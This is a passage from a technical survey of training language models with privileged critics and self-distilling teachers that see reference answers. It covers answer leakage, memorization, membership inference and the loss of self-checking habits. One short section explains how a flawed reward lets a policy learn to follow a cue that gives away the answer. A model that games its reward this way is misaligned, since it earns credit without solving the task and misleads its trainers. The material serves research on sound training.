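Critics for language models normally read the whole attempt so far, so they have the history that Baisero and Amato require. But they can still be wrong, and a critic that sees a worked solution may overrate text that resembles it. Suppose a policy with a 30% chance of success writes a line that resembles the reference solution. The policy can't continue the solution from there, so its chance stays at 30%, but the critic predicts 60% because of the resemblance. With full bootstrapping, the line gets an advantage of +0.30 for resembling the solution, and the policy would be learning the solution's wording from the critic's error. At λ = 1, the line's advantage doesn't include the mistaken prediction.

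Long responses make bootstrapping heavier than it looks. At λ = 0.99, the real reward has a weight of only about 0.00004 in the advantage of a token 1,000 places before the end. Several trainers therefore adjust λ to the length L of the response:

$$\lambda(L)=1-\frac{1}{\alpha L}$$

This keeps the real reward's weight at the first token near e^(−1/α) for any long response. The weight is about 8% for α = 0.4 and 51% for α = 1.5.

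The derivation doesn't cover the way some methods use a privileged score. One example is *SWEET-RL* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), which Venkatraman and colleagues describe as the closest earlier method for language models. It trains a model that is given privileged information to score an agent's whole turns, using pairs of attempts in which one earned more reward than the other. The scores then determine which turns serve as good and bad examples for the policy. Because each score depends on the action and the trainer never subtracts it from a real reward, the scorer's errors aren't guaranteed to cancel.

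### What the answer adds for a critic

Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026) point out in *Best Practice Critic Optimization* that an ideal critic would gain nothing from seeing the reference answer, since a mathematics question usually determines its answer. They argue that seeing it helps in practice because real critics are limited.

Trainers measure a critic by its *explained variance*:

$$\mathrm{EV}=1-\frac{\mathrm{Var}(R-V)}{\mathrm{Var}(R)}$$

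An explained variance of 1 means the critic predicts R perfectly, and 0 means it does no better than a constant. At λ = 1, the advantage is R − V, so a higher explained variance means the advantages vary less.

Venkatraman and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 with λ = 1 in four settings. In two settings with short procedural reasoning tasks, the critic received the correct answer. In Sudoku, it received the completed grid while the policy filled in one cell per turn. In a task about program inputs and outputs, it received the three other attempts in the group and their rewards. In every setting, the privileged critic explained more variance than an ordinary one, and the policies trained with it earned the most training reward. The gain was largest in Sudoku, where an ordinary critic has to solve much of the puzzle to determine whether a half-filled grid can be completed.

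These results come from two or three runs per method and cover reward on the training tasks, so they don't show how well the policies handle new tasks. The two kinds of critic had the same computing resources, which makes the comparison between them fairer than the one with GRPO, where the runs with critics used up to twice as many processors.

### Better predictions without better policies

Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, found that showing the critic the reference answer and a solution greatly improved its predictions but made almost no difference to the policy. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,000 mathematics problems with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the standard algorithm that uses a critic. The privileged critic saw the answer and solution, while the ordinary critic saw only what the policy saw. In the run where they compared the critics, the two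 were nearly identical at the start of a response. At the last token, after 100 training steps, the privileged critic explained 0.97 of the variance and the ordinary critic explained 0.53. Yet the resulting policies differed by at most 0.9 percentage points on held-out problems at every batch size tested, and by at most 0.3 points on the average of five benchmarks.

The timing of the improvement may explain this. By the last token, the policy has normally written its final answer, so a critic with the reference can predict the reward well by comparing the two. But the policy made the choices that determined the answer earlier, when the reference helped the critic much less. Noise reduction should matter most when each update uses few attempts, but the difference in accuracy remained small even with 16 attempts per update, so large batches aren't the whole explanation.

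Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern over the course of a response in *VASPO*. They froze a policy, stopped 128 of its attempts at 20%, 50% and 80% of their length, and sampled eight continuations from each point, which gave the critics 3,072 outcomes to predict. Seeing a worked solution made a critic's predictions worse at 20% and better at 80%, and its effect at 50% was unclear. The improvement at 80% was largest for attempts that had originally ended in a wrong answer. Of the three critics, the one with the solution had the smallest prediction error overall, but the ordinary critic's predicted probabilities matched actual success rates most closely.

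The early loss makes sense if a critic has to predict what this particular policy will do. A solution shows one way to solve the problem, but not whether the policy will find that way or another. Near the end, the policy has made most of its choices, and the solution helps the critic spot a mistake. Sudoku would be an exception because the critic can compare every filled cell with the completed grid, so the solution is useful from the first turn.

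Wu and colleagues found that the policy improved when only the critic saw the solution. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 averaged 55.74% on four mathematics tests, compared with 53.50% for PPO with an ordinary critic. On logic puzzles about knights and knaves, it scored 59.65%, compared with 59.19% for PPO. The full VASPO method, which also scales some advantages using the preferences of a teacher that sees the solution, reached 56.28% on the mathematics tests and 60.81% on the puzzles.

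VASPO updates its critic on each new batch before using it to compute that batch's advantages. By the independence condition, this should introduce some bias, because the critic has already learned from the rewards of the attempts it scores. But when Wu and colleagues removed this step from the full method, the averages fell to 55.00% and 58.84%. They attribute the step's benefit to the critic keeping up with the changing policy. This benefit may have outweighed the harm from the bias, but the experiment didn't measure that harm.

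### Showing the critic other attempts

A critic needs information about both what a correct solution looks like and how the policy tends to succeed or fail. The reference answer helps only with the first. In *Privy to the Foil*, Liang, Tang and colleagues (2026) introduced πPPO, which provides both by showing the critic other attempts at the same problem, each labeled right or wrong. πPPO samples eight attempts per problem. To score one attempt, the critic receives one success and one failure from the other seven. If all seven succeeded, it receives two successes, and if all seven failed, it receives two failures and the reference answer. The critic never uses the attempt it is scoring as an example, so the independence condition holds.

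Liang and colleagues trained two models with λ = 1 and compared several versions of the critic's input. The scores are average accuracy on five sets of competition mathematics problems.

| What the critic sees besides the attempt | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (ordinary PPO) | 43.5% | 47.9% |
| The reference answer only | 45.6% | 48.5% |
| Other attempts without labels | 44.1% | 48.8% |
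| Labeled attempts with the same outcome | 43.6% | 48.6% |
| Labeled attempts, one right and one wrong where possible | 50.3% | 51.6% |

The answer alone added 2.1 and 0.6 points, while the contrast between a success and a failure added 6.8 and 3.7. The full version beat GRPO, which scored 45.2% and 48.3%. Liang and colleagues checked the critics against 256 sampled continuations of each of many unfinished attempts. Late in a response, the πPPO critic ranked eventual successes above eventual failures about 94% of the time, compared with 78% for the ordinary critic. Policies trained with critics of only 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters still scored 47.8% and 49.9%.

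This is encouraging for anyone who wants to use the reference answer as little as possible in training, because the most useful information came from the policy's own attempts. The critic needed the answer only when all the other attempts had failed. A program still needs the answer to label the attempts, but GRPO requires those labels too.

### Learning a small problem set too well

The derivation shows that a critic that sees the answer does not bias the gradient of reward on the training problems. But if memorizing the answers to those problems raises the reward, unbiased updates move the policy toward memorizing them, and less noisy updates do so faster. The critic can therefore speed up overfitting without leaking the answers.

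Qi and colleagues saw something like this in a deliberately small experiment. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve. Each run had 1,500 rounds of 1,024 attempts, or about 1,050 attempts per problem. When the critic saw the reference answer, it explained more variance and the training reward rose faster. Accuracy on AIME 2025, which was not in the training set, also rose faster at first, but it peaked and began to decline earlier than with an ordinary critic.

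The experiment doesn't isolate overfitting as the cause, because the policy updates used λ = 0.99, which made them rely heavily on the critic's predictions. In a later comparison without the reference answer, training with λ = 0.99 also led to a decline on AIME after an early peak. With λ = 1, the policy avoided the decline but learned more slowly. Bootstrapped errors might therefore explain some of the earlier peak. Running the critic that sees the reference answer at λ = 1 on the same 1,460 problems would help separate the two explanations.

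The drawback disappeared on a larger set of about 40,300 problems, where the critic with the answer learned faster and produced a policy with better AIME scores. Worked solutions also helped modestly, though only about 7,300 of the problems had them. In a third test, a judge graded open-ended responses against a rubric that the critic also saw. The critic explained more variance, but the policy did no better. Qi and colleagues suggest that the task may have been too easy for the extra information to matter.

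It isn't clear why the answer helped the policy here but helped so little in Wei and colleagues' experiments, which also used a fairly large set of mathematics problems. The models and training recipes differed in many ways. The amount of bootstrapping may be part of the reason, since a policy that learns more from the critic's predictions should gain more when those predictions improve. Qi and colleagues got their best results in the small experiment with α = 0.4, which gives the real reward about 8% of the weight at the first token. Wei and colleagues compared their two critics at α = 1.5, which gives it about 51%.

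Wei and colleagues also looked at when a critic is worth having. All the critics in their main comparisons with GRPO had privileged information. On mathematics, with four attempts per update, the best critic-based version averaged 43.0%, compared with 40.3% for GRPO. With 1,024 attempts, the two were level at about 48%. For command-line agents, the critic saw the hidden grading tests and the target state. Its best lead over GRPO was 4.7 points with 128 attempts per update and 5.9 points with 512, but only 0.2 points with 2,048. The agent results come from one training run per setting. They fit the view that a critic mainly reduces noise, which a trainer can also do by collecting more attempts.

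### A reward that already leaks

An unbiased critic also preserves any flaws in the reward. Suppose that in the two-action example, A means following a cue in the prompt that gives away the answer, and B means trying to solve the problem but, for now, failing. The gradient is still 0.25 in favor of A. If the critic always predicts 0.5, every update is exactly 0.25, so the policy learns to follow the cue from updates that have no noise.

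The same is true of undeserved credit, such as the credit an oracle gives to vague questions. Giving the critic the reference answer doesn't help, because the critic is trained to predict the oracle's reward, whether or not the question deserves it. A high explained variance would then show only that the critic predicts the faulty reward well.

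## How a teacher that sees the answer passes it to the student

A critic that sees the answer gives the trainer one number at a time, and errors in that number can cancel when the trainer subtracts it from a real reward. A *privileged teacher* has much more influence because it gives the trainer a target for every possible next token. In on-policy self-distillation, the same model is both the teacher and the policy, which is called the *student*.

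### Training toward a better-informed copy

The original algorithm, OPSD, comes from *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026). Its premise is that a capable model can make sense of a correct solution it is shown and then teach its less informed self. Robert and Qader describe each round of training in detail:

1. The student reads the question and writes an attempt of up to 1,024 tokens.
2. The teacher's prompt contains the question, the reference solution and an instruction to solve the problem with its own reasoning. The teacher writes nothing. At each position in the student's attempt, it gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary.
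3. The trainer measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's at each position and averages the result over the attempt.
4. The trainer updates the student to reduce this average. The teacher keeps the weights the model had before training.

The distance at position t is a Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$D_t=\sum_v P_T(v)\log\frac{P_T(v)}{P_S(v)}$$

where P_T(v) and P_S(v) are the teacher's and student's probabilities for token v. The update raises or lowers the student's score for each token in proportion to P_T(v) − P_S(v). Suppose the student has written "3 × 4 =" and gives "12" a probability of 0.6. A teacher that has read the answer might give it 0.95, so the update makes "12" more likely.

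In OPSD, the student gets a target for every token of a single short attempt, whereas GRPO may need eight attempts of up to 16,000 tokens each. This saves less computing time than the token counts suggest. Robert and Qader cite a comparison at equal budgets in which an OPSD step took 20.6 seconds and a GRPO step 11.2. OPSD's advantage is that it needs fewer steps.

*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* introduced a close relative, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), within days of OPSD. The SDPO teacher reads feedback on the student's attempt, such as the error message from a program that crashed. For questions with only a right-or-wrong mark, it can instead read one of the student's own correct attempts at the same question. The teacher's weights are a slow-moving average of the student's. In the version that *MulFeRL* (2026) used as a baseline, GPT-4o wrote the feedback.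 An SDPO teacher can see the answer even without a reference solution, because a correct attempt ends with the answer and a failed test may print the expected output.

### Students that cite a missing solution

Yang and colleagues used OPSD to train Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, a model that answers questions about images. The teacher read verified solutions written by a much larger model. In the output described earlier, the student refers to a "reference solution" it never received and uses the number of values in that solution to decide how many prices a sample contains.

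The number of such references rose throughout 100 training steps. Accuracy on validation questions peaked within the first 10 to 20 steps and then fell. The divergence between teacher and student dropped briefly and then levelled off near its starting value. When the student learned from a separate teacher with no privileged information, the divergence kept shrinking.

The learning rate may also have contributed to the early peak. Yang and colleagues set it ten times higher for OPSD than for GRPO, following the original implementations, and a high learning rate can make training unstable by itself.

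### The part of the loss that no student can remove

Yang and colleagues explain the stalled divergence with a short derivation. Let r be the reference solution, and let T_r(v) be the probability that a teacher with that solution gives to token v. The question and the text so far are fixed. Averaging over the solutions that the question might have come with gives the average teacher,

$$\bar T(v)=\mathbb{E}_r\big[T_r(v)\big]$$

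The student can't see r, so it must give the same probabilities whichever solution the teacher has. Its expected loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_r\sum_v T_r(v)\log\frac{T_r(v)}{P_S(v)}$$

Multiplying and dividing by the average teacher's probability inside the logarithm splits this into two sums:

$$\mathbb{E}_r\sum_v T_r(v)\log\frac{T_r(v)}{\bar T(v)}\;+\;\sum_v \bar T(v)\log\frac{\bar T(v)}{P_S(v)}$$

The second sum is zero when the student matches the average teacher, so training can remove it. The first sum, which doesn't contain the student's probabilities, is the conditional mutual information between the next token and the reference solution, given the question and the text so far.

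Suppose there are two equally likely solutions. With one, the teacher gives some token a probability of 0.9, and with the other it gives 0.1. All the remaining probability is on a single alternative token. The average teacher gives each token 0.5, so the best student does too, and its loss is

$$0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.5}+0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.5}=0.368\text{ nats}$$

A student that assigns the first token a probability of 0.7 has an average loss of 0.455 nats. Training can reduce this loss by 0.087 nats, but the other 0.368 remains regardless of model size.

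This identity is exact only for the divergence defined above. *DemoPSD* applies the result to SDPO, but writes SDPO's loss with the student's and teacher's roles reversed. Under that loss, the best student in the example is still at 0.5, but the remaining loss is 0.511 nats, which does not equal the mutual information.

### From a leftover loss to a leaked answer

The leftover loss doesn't depend on the student, so it can't affect the average update. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this and locate the harm in updates from individual examples. For a given solution r, the gradient is

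$$g(r)=-\sum_v \bar T(v)\,\nabla_\theta\log P_S(v)\;-\;\sum_v\big[T_r(v)-\bar T(v)\big]\nabla_\theta\log P_S(v)$$

The first sum moves the student toward the average teacher. The second is a deviation specific to r that averages to zero over the possible solutions. In the example, once the student is at 0.5, the first sum is zero and the deviation pushes the token's logit by +0.4 or −0.4, depending on the solution.

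Yang and colleagues argue that the first sum dominates early in training, when the student improves quickly. It then shrinks while the deviations stay the same size. Each update starts from the model the last one produced, so deviations that average to zero need not cancel. Yang and colleagues conclude that these deviations gradually teach the student to infer the solution from the question.

Accumulated noise could well explain the falling accuracy, but it is less clear why noise would lead the student to know the solution. If features of the question predict the solution, the average teacher for that question already reflects this, and the student learns it through the first sum. If they don't, guessing the solution raises the loss on new questions and lowers it only when the same question appears again with the same solution.

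That can happen in practice, because training sets usually pair each question with one solution. The deviations for such a question all push the student in the same direction, so the student in the example would move from 0.5 toward 0.9. This is memorization, and it doesn't require accumulated noise. But it is unlikely to explain much of what Yang and colleagues saw, because 100 batches of 256 questions cover only about a fifth of their 123,000 problems.

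A simpler explanation for the references to a missing solution is that every teacher prompt contains one, so teachers tend to mention it regardless of its content. Averaging over solutions preserves this tendency, so even a student that matched the average teacher perfectly would cite a "reference solution". Yang and colleagues note that OPSD would make a student copy a phrase such as "according to the hint". The rising counts show that the student has learned to write as if it had the solution, but not that it has learned what the solution contains. A direct test would check whether the answers it attributes to the solution are right more often than its other answers.

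Yang and colleagues also tried two reduced targets, one that kept only the teacher's most probable token and one that kept only the student's. References to the missing solution increased with both, and were most frequent with the teacher's token and least frequent with the student's. Yang and colleagues think this confirms their account, but it also fits simple copying, since a target made only of the teacher's most probable tokens trains the student most strongly toward the teacher's phrasing.

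The formula they give for the size of the deviation is incomplete. It says that the mean squared deviation is

$$\sum_v \mathrm{Var}_r\big[T_r(v)\big]\;\big\|\nabla_\theta\log P_S(v)\big\|^2$$

The formula treats token probabilities as if they varied independently, which they can't, because they must add up to 1. The paper's appendix includes the missing covariances, states that they are generally nonzero, and calls the formula a lower bound. In the two-token example, the formula gives 0.08 when the true value is 0.16.

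The formula isn't always a lower bound. In a very simple model, one parameter might raise the probability of two synonyms equally, while the solution determines only which synonym the teacher prefers. The effects on that parameter cancel, so the true deviation is zero while the formula gives a positive number. The mutual information is also positive, so the deviation doesn't always grow with it either. Real models have far more parameters, and their deviations won't vanish like this. But the mutual information alone doesn't determine how strongly the solution affects training.

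### A perfect teacher with nothing to pass on

*PAST* (Feng, Feng and Chen, 2026) proves the same decomposition and gives an example in which the mutual information is large but the student learns nothing. The task is to write a string of T identical bits. The student picks each bit by a fair coin toss, so it succeeds with probability 2^(1−T), or about 0.2% for ten bits. The teacher reads the student's finished attempt and predicts its last bit at every position. If the teacher wrote its own string this way, all the bits would match and it would succeed every time.

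At each position, the last bit is still equally likely to be 0 or 1 given what the student can see. The average teacher therefore gives both values equal probability, as the student already does. The mutual information is ln 2, or 0.693 nats, but exact training on the average teacher leaves the student unchanged. The teacher's privileged information here is the rest of the student's attempt rather than a reference solution, but the decomposition treats both the same way. The example shows that mutual information measures how much of the teacher's behavior depends on what only the teacher can see, not how much of that reaches the student.

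Feng and colleagues also prove that a teacher's advice helps the student if, averaged over everything the student can't see, it shifts probability toward tokens from which the student itself is more likely to succeed. Their method gives the teacher both the reference solution and the student's finished attempt, then trains the teacher to reach right answers after failed attempts while staying close to the student's way of writing.

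After 100 updates of Qwen3-1.7B, this method averaged 48.4% on three competition tests. Plain OPSD averaged 42.8%, GRPO 40.5% and the untrained model 38.6%. Showing the teacher the attempt but not training the teacher added only 0.6 points to OPSD, and training the teacher without showing it the attempt added 0.1. Plain OPSD's lead over GRPO shows that the early decline in Yang and colleagues' experiment is not inevitable, although the models and tasks were different.

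### Traces of individual training records

Privacy research gives evidence that students retain something specific to their training examples. In *membership inference*, an attacker tries to determine whether a particular record was in a model's training set. In *Leaky Students*, Lu, Patterson and colleagues (2026) tested this on 15 students trained in mathematics, medicine or programming. Each student read only the questions, while a separate teacher read the reference answers.

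The attacker knows a question and its reference answer, and has eight comparison models trained in the same way but without that record. The attacker samples new attempts from the student and looks for tokens to which the student gives a higher probability than any of the comparison models do. The resulting score ranked a training record above an unused one 87.5% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%. Measuring the probability the student gave to the reference answer itself revealed almost nothing, and was right 51.6% of the time for one mathematics student. The student was never trained to write the reference answer, so the traces were in how it wrote its own attempts.

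Lu and colleagues tested self-distillation on only one model. The signal was weaker than with a separate teacher, but it grew as training continued.

The traces could come from the questions rather than the reference answers, because the student also trained on the questions, and unused records differed from training records in both question and answer. Comparing students trained on the same questions with different reference answers would separate the effect of the answers from that of the questions. The traces also don't imply that the student learned badly, since every student in the main experiment did better on a test in its field after training than before.

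Lu and colleagues limited each record's influence by capping its gradient and adding random noise while training a small set of added weights. The attack then did about as well as guessing, but the gain in mathematics fell from 5.0 points to 1.7, and the gain in medicine almost disappeared. This fits the view that updates from individual examples can carry information about specific records, even if the average update doesn't.

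### Letting the verifier set the direction

Yang and colleagues' own remedy, RLSD, stops using the teacher's probabilities as a target. The student samples a group of attempts, and a program marks them and calculates GRPO's usual advantage A for each one. The teacher, which sees only the final answer, then determines how much of that advantage each token gets. For a token yₜ in a right attempt, the weight is

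$$w_t=\frac{P_T(y_t)}{P_S(y_t)}$$

In a correct attempt, tokens that the answer makes more probable therefore get more credit. In a wrong attempt, the ratio is inverted, so tokens that the answer makes less probable get more blame. If the equation is 2x + 3 = 7 and the answer is x = 2, "2x = 4" should get a high weight in a correct attempt, while "therefore" should get a weight near 1.

The trainer limits the weight to between 0.8 and 1.2 and mixes it with the plain advantage:

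$$\hat A_t=A\big[(1-\lambda)+\lambda\,\text{clip}(w_t,\,0.8,\,1.2)\big]$$

The mixing factor λ starts at 0.5 and falls to zero over the first 50 steps. The teacher can therefore change a token's advantage by at most 10%, and the last 150 of the 200 steps are ordinary GRPO.

Yang and colleagues published scores for only one model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct. RLSD averaged 56.18% over five benchmarks, compared with 53.86% for GRPO, 52.49% for OPSD and 51.49% before training. Adding OPSD's loss to GRPO's gave 52.91%, so how the two signals are combined seems to matter.

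### How the reference still affects the update

In RLSD, the reference answer affects only the size of each token's update and never its sign. Yang and colleagues claim that this makes RLSD structurally immune to leakage, but it doesn't, because an update to the model is a sum over many tokens, and changing the sizes of the terms changes the direction of the sum.

Suppose a student chooses between tokens A and B with equal probability, and each leads to a right answer half the time. Right attempts have an advantage of +1 and wrong ones −1, so GRPO favors neither token on average. Now suppose a teacher that sees the answer gives A a probability of 0.9 and B 0.1. At the start of training, RLSD assigns the following advantages.

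| Token | In a right attempt | In a wrong attempt | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1.1 | −0.9 | +0.1 |
| B | +0.9 | −1.1 | −0.1 |

The student learns to prefer A, although A is no more likely to lead to a right answer. This happens without any advantage changing sign. The subtraction argument for critics doesn't apply here, because the weight depends on the token and multiplies the reward.

The effect is small, however. The average push on A's logit is 0.05, compared with 0.4 under OPSD, and it fades to zero by step 50. RLSD also gives credit only to tokens the student writes, so it can hardly reinforce mentions of a reference solution if the student almost never makes them. OPSD, in contrast, can raise the probability of a phrase the student has never used.

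These limits make it plausible that RLSD leaks much less than OPSD. The stronger claim that RLSD is immune to leakage is hard to reconcile with the earlier experiment in which the target kept only the student's most likely token. Yang and colleagues attribute the leakage there to a weight that depends on the reference, and RLSD's weight depends on the same ratio. They did not publish a count of how often RLSD's outputs mention a missing solution, which would have been the most direct test.

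### Contrasting a right answer with a wrong one

Heakl, Shaker and colleagues (2026), in *CEPO*, accept the claim of immunity but argue that RLSD's weights are poorly targeted. A decisive step and a filler word can have the same ratio of teacher to student probability. Their method, Contrastive Evidence Policy Optimization, adds a second teacher that reads a wrong answer from one of the student's failed attempts. The weight for a right attempt compares the two teachers, and wrong attempts again turn the ratio upside down:

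$$w_t=\frac{P_T^{+}(y_t)}{P_T^{-}(y_t)}$$

If both teachers give "therefore" a probability of 0.3, its weight is 1. If the teacher with the right answer gives a step a probability of 0.6 and the other gives it 0.2, the ratio is 3, which the trainer limits to 1.5. The extra teacher slightly increases training time, from 6 hours 15 minutes for 50 steps with RLSD to 6 hours 34 minutes.

The contrast creates a leakage risk because the two teachers' predictions probably differ most at the token that states the final answer. A correct attempt that states the answer early would then get extra credit for that token, even if the answer was a guess.

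Heakl and colleagues trained two small models on geometry problems for 50 steps. The table shows their average scores on five benchmarks. It also includes Yang and colleagues' results for the 8B model, which come from a partly different set of benchmarks.

| Method | Qwen3-VL-2B | Qwen3-VL-4B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.73% | 58.36% | 51.49% |
| GRPO | 41.17% | 57.43% | 53.86% |
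| OPSD | 34.96% | 56.23% | 52.49% |
| SDPO | 35.70% | 55.75% | 52.74% |
| RLSD | 40.97% | 58.51% | 56.18% |
| CEPO | 43.43% | 60.56% | Not tested |

The RLSD figure for the 2B model is the mean of its five listed scores, because the average that Heakl and colleagues print, 40.05%, doesn't match those scores. With either figure, RLSD did no better than GRPO on the smallest model and about one point better on the 4B model, so the 2.3-point lead that Yang and colleagues found may not be typical.

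CEPO had the highest average on both models, but its learning rate was five times that of the other methods. In a run of only 50 steps, that difference could account for part of its lead. Heakl and colleagues attribute the low scores of OPSD and SDPO to leakage, but they didn't measure leakage directly. On the 4B model, even GRPO, which has no teacher that could leak the answer, scored lower than the untrained model.

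### Following the teacher less where it disagrees

*DemoPSD* keeps the teacher's probabilities as a target but blends them with the student's:

$$P_{\text{target}}(v)\propto P_T(v)^{1-\alpha}\,P_S(v)^{\alpha}$$

The blending factor α grows with the disagreement between teacher and student, up to a maximum of 0.15, on the theory that strong disagreement means the privileged information is distorting the teacher's predictions. If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.9 and the student gives it 0.5, the target at maximum blending is 0.87, which is still close to the teacher's prediction. In training, α averaged only 0.03 to 0.06.

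The paper proves that blending reduces the "leakage rate", which it defines as the squared difference between the teacher's and student's log-probabilities, multiplied by (1 − α)². This follows from the definition, since any positive α makes the product smaller. Maximum blending reduces the rate by 28%. The proof covers the strength of the signal at one moment, not what the student eventually learns. If α were the same everywhere, blending would only scale down every update, much like a lower learning rate. Any other benefit has to come from weakening some tokens' signals more than others.

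The experiments used Qwen3-4B-Instruct and multiple-choice science questions, and the privileged information was one of the student's own correct attempts. *DemoPSD* averaged 65.1%, compared with 63.4% for SDPO and 60.5% for GRPO. The gain depended on tuning how sharply α responds to disagreement. In biology, *DemoPSD* scored 39.3% with one setting and 36.9% with another, the same as SDPO.

The difference was larger on GPQA Extended, a set of harder science questions from outside the training data. *DemoPSD* finished with an average of 54.4% and SDPO with 46.5%. SDPO's accuracy in chemistry fell from 40.5% to 28.6% during training. The paper uses these scores as a proxy for leakage, but ordinary overfitting to the training questions would produce the same decline. A control that trained SDPO with uniformly weaker updates would show whether blending does more than slow that overfitting.

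## Which privileged information helps a student and which harms it

Trainers have given privileged teachers a full solution, only the final answer, part of a reasoning trace, a hint, a rubric, a critique of the student's attempt, or the error message from a crashed program. Robert and Qader propose a rule for choosing among these, which is that privileged information helps only if the student could reconstruct it from what it can see at test time.

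### A rule from robotics

Robert and Qader take the rule from research on robots. In *Learning by Cheating* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2019), one agent learned to drive with access to the exact layout of the scene. A second agent, which had only a camera, then learned by imitating the first. This worked because the second agent could infer the layout from the camera images.

Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2021) showed that a student can learn a poor policy by imitating a teacher whose knowledge it can't recover. They called the shortfall the *imitation gap*. The heaven-and-hell task used to test critics illustrates it. A teacher that already knows which side of the fork leads to heaven goes straight there, turning left in half of the attempts and right in the other half. It never needs to ask the priest, so a student that imitates it never learns to ask and turns either way with equal probability.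 The student reaches heaven half the time, although an agent that asked first would always reach it.

The rule is harder to apply to mathematics than to driving. A strong enough student could use the question alone to work out almost anything the teacher reads, while a weak one could reconstruct very little. Robert and Qader therefore rank contexts by how directly they presuppose the solution. The final answer is the riskiest, followed by the worked solution, the reasoning trace, the plan, the rubric, and finally feedback on errors. They acknowledge that the evidence only partly supports this order.

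### Answers, solutions and hints compared

The strongest support for hints comes from *DOPD* (2026), in which a strong model taught a weaker one. Robert and Qader report that the student scored 63.0 on C-Eval, a set of exam questions, when the teacher had no privileged information, 59.5 when the teacher had the final answer, and 71.3 when it had hints that described the steps without carrying them out. The teacher was a different model from the student, so the result may not apply to self-distillation.

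Tian and colleagues compared five teacher contexts for self-distillation by training three sizes of Qwen3, a model that can either write a long reasoning trace before its answer (*thinking mode*) or respond directly. The teacher's context contained the full solution, the answer alone, or one of three hints: a named method, a description of the problem that favored no method, or the problem's category. The hints averaged 18 to 39 tokens, compared with 657 for the solutions. The scores below are means of each student's best results on three mathematics competitions.

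| Student | Before training | Full solution | Answer only | Best hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 35.9% | 43.9% | 42.1% | 43.6% (category) |
| Qwen3-4B | 60.3% | 63.4% | 63.6% | 64.8% (description) |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.1% | 66.7% | 66.8% | 68.2% (method) |

Picking the best of three hints after the fact inflates the results in the last column, but the description and the category also beat the full solution at the two larger model sizes, averaged over three training seeds. The choice matters surprisingly little. Even a category label, which gives almost no information about how to solve a problem, did nearly as well as the full solution on the smallest model.

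Shrestha and Tessier (2026), in *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation*, got a very different result for hints. They trained Qwen3-8B with a teacher that didn't use thinking mode and tested it on AIME 2024. The student scored 61.1% when the teacher read the standard solution, 66.7% when it read only the answer, and 31.1% when it read a few points of general advice. The student scored highest, 69.4%, when the teacher read a full reasoning trace written by Qwen3-8B itself. This nearly reverses the proposed ranking. Tian and colleagues' teacher did use thinking mode, which may partly explain why their hints worked better.

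There is less evidence on rubrics and program feedback. Robert and Qader describe an experiment in which a teacher with a rubric preserved the variety of the student's solutions but improved accuracy only a little. Rubrics written by people worked much better than rubrics written by a model. SDPO used feedback from running the student's programs and reached 48.8% on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench v6, compared with 41.2% for GRPO. That comparison favors self-distillation with feedback over reinforcement learning, but it doesn't show that an error message helps the student more than a reference program would.

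### Losing the habit of checking

Models trained for long reasoning check their results, backtrack and try alternatives before they answer. A teacher given the solution has little need to do this, so its student may unlearn these habits, much as the student in the fork task never learned to visit the priest.

Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, trained five thinking models with a teacher that read full solutions. All five models' average scores across three mathematics competitions fell. Qwen3-1.7B had the largest drop, from 37.2% to 30.8%, a relative drop of 17%. OLMo-7B-Think had the smallest, from 61.2% to 60.4%.

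The training attempts stopped at 4,096 tokens, whereas the tests allowed 38,912, so the short attempts alone might have made the models worse at long reasoning. Kaur and colleagues tested this by having Qwen3-8B teach the 1.7B student under the same limit. The student's accuracy rose to 39.2% when the teacher didn't have the solution and fell to 35.0% when it did, so the short attempts can't be the only cause of the drop.

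The harm appeared only when the token limit was high. With a limit of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, the self-distilled students did as well as the original models or better. With 32,000 or more, they did no better and often worse, and their responses were much shorter. When the teacher had the solution, it also wrote short responses but still solved the problems. The students learned to write short responses too, but they had to solve the problems without seeing the solution.

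Kaur and colleagues looked for the cause in individual tokens. They defined a *fork* as a position where the teacher's most likely token had a probability below 0.25, so the reasoning could plausibly go several ways. In Qwen3-4B's thinking traces, showing the teacher the solution reduced the median share of forks from about 8.3% to 3.5%. In a version of the model that responds directly, the share stayed near 6%. Where the student reconsidered its work, the teacher encouraged words such as "wait" if it had not seen the solution and discouraged them if it had. The trained students also wrote fewer such words, even after allowing for their shorter responses.

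In both this study and *Self-Distillation Zero* (2026), the harm depended on whether the student used thinking mode during training. *Self-Distillation Zero* reports that Qwen3-4B lost 9.8, 10.8 and 8.3 points on the three competitions when it was trained in thinking mode. The model kept most of its accuracy when it was trained with thinking mode off and tested with it on.

Two later studies make it less certain that discouraging words like "wait" causes the damage. Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, found that the teacher discouraged these words whether or not the student used thinking mode, although training hurt the student with thinking mode and helped it without. When they stopped penalizing the words, the student used them about as often as before and its accuracy didn't improve. But they tested this only on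 students trained without thinking mode, where there was no loss to repair.

Li, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models*, found that a student's accuracy could fall while its responses grew longer. When teacher and student both used thinking mode, the accuracy of three Qwen3 models fell by an average of 2.8 points and their responses grew 17.9% longer. This study limited training attempts to 1,024 tokens and used a different loss function, which may explain why the responses didn't get shorter.

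### Fewer ways to solve a problem

A student's solutions can also become less varied, even if the teacher reads only what the student could have written. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, studied teachers that read one of the student's own correct attempts, as in SDPO. By the reconstruction rule, such an attempt should be among the safest kinds of privileged information.

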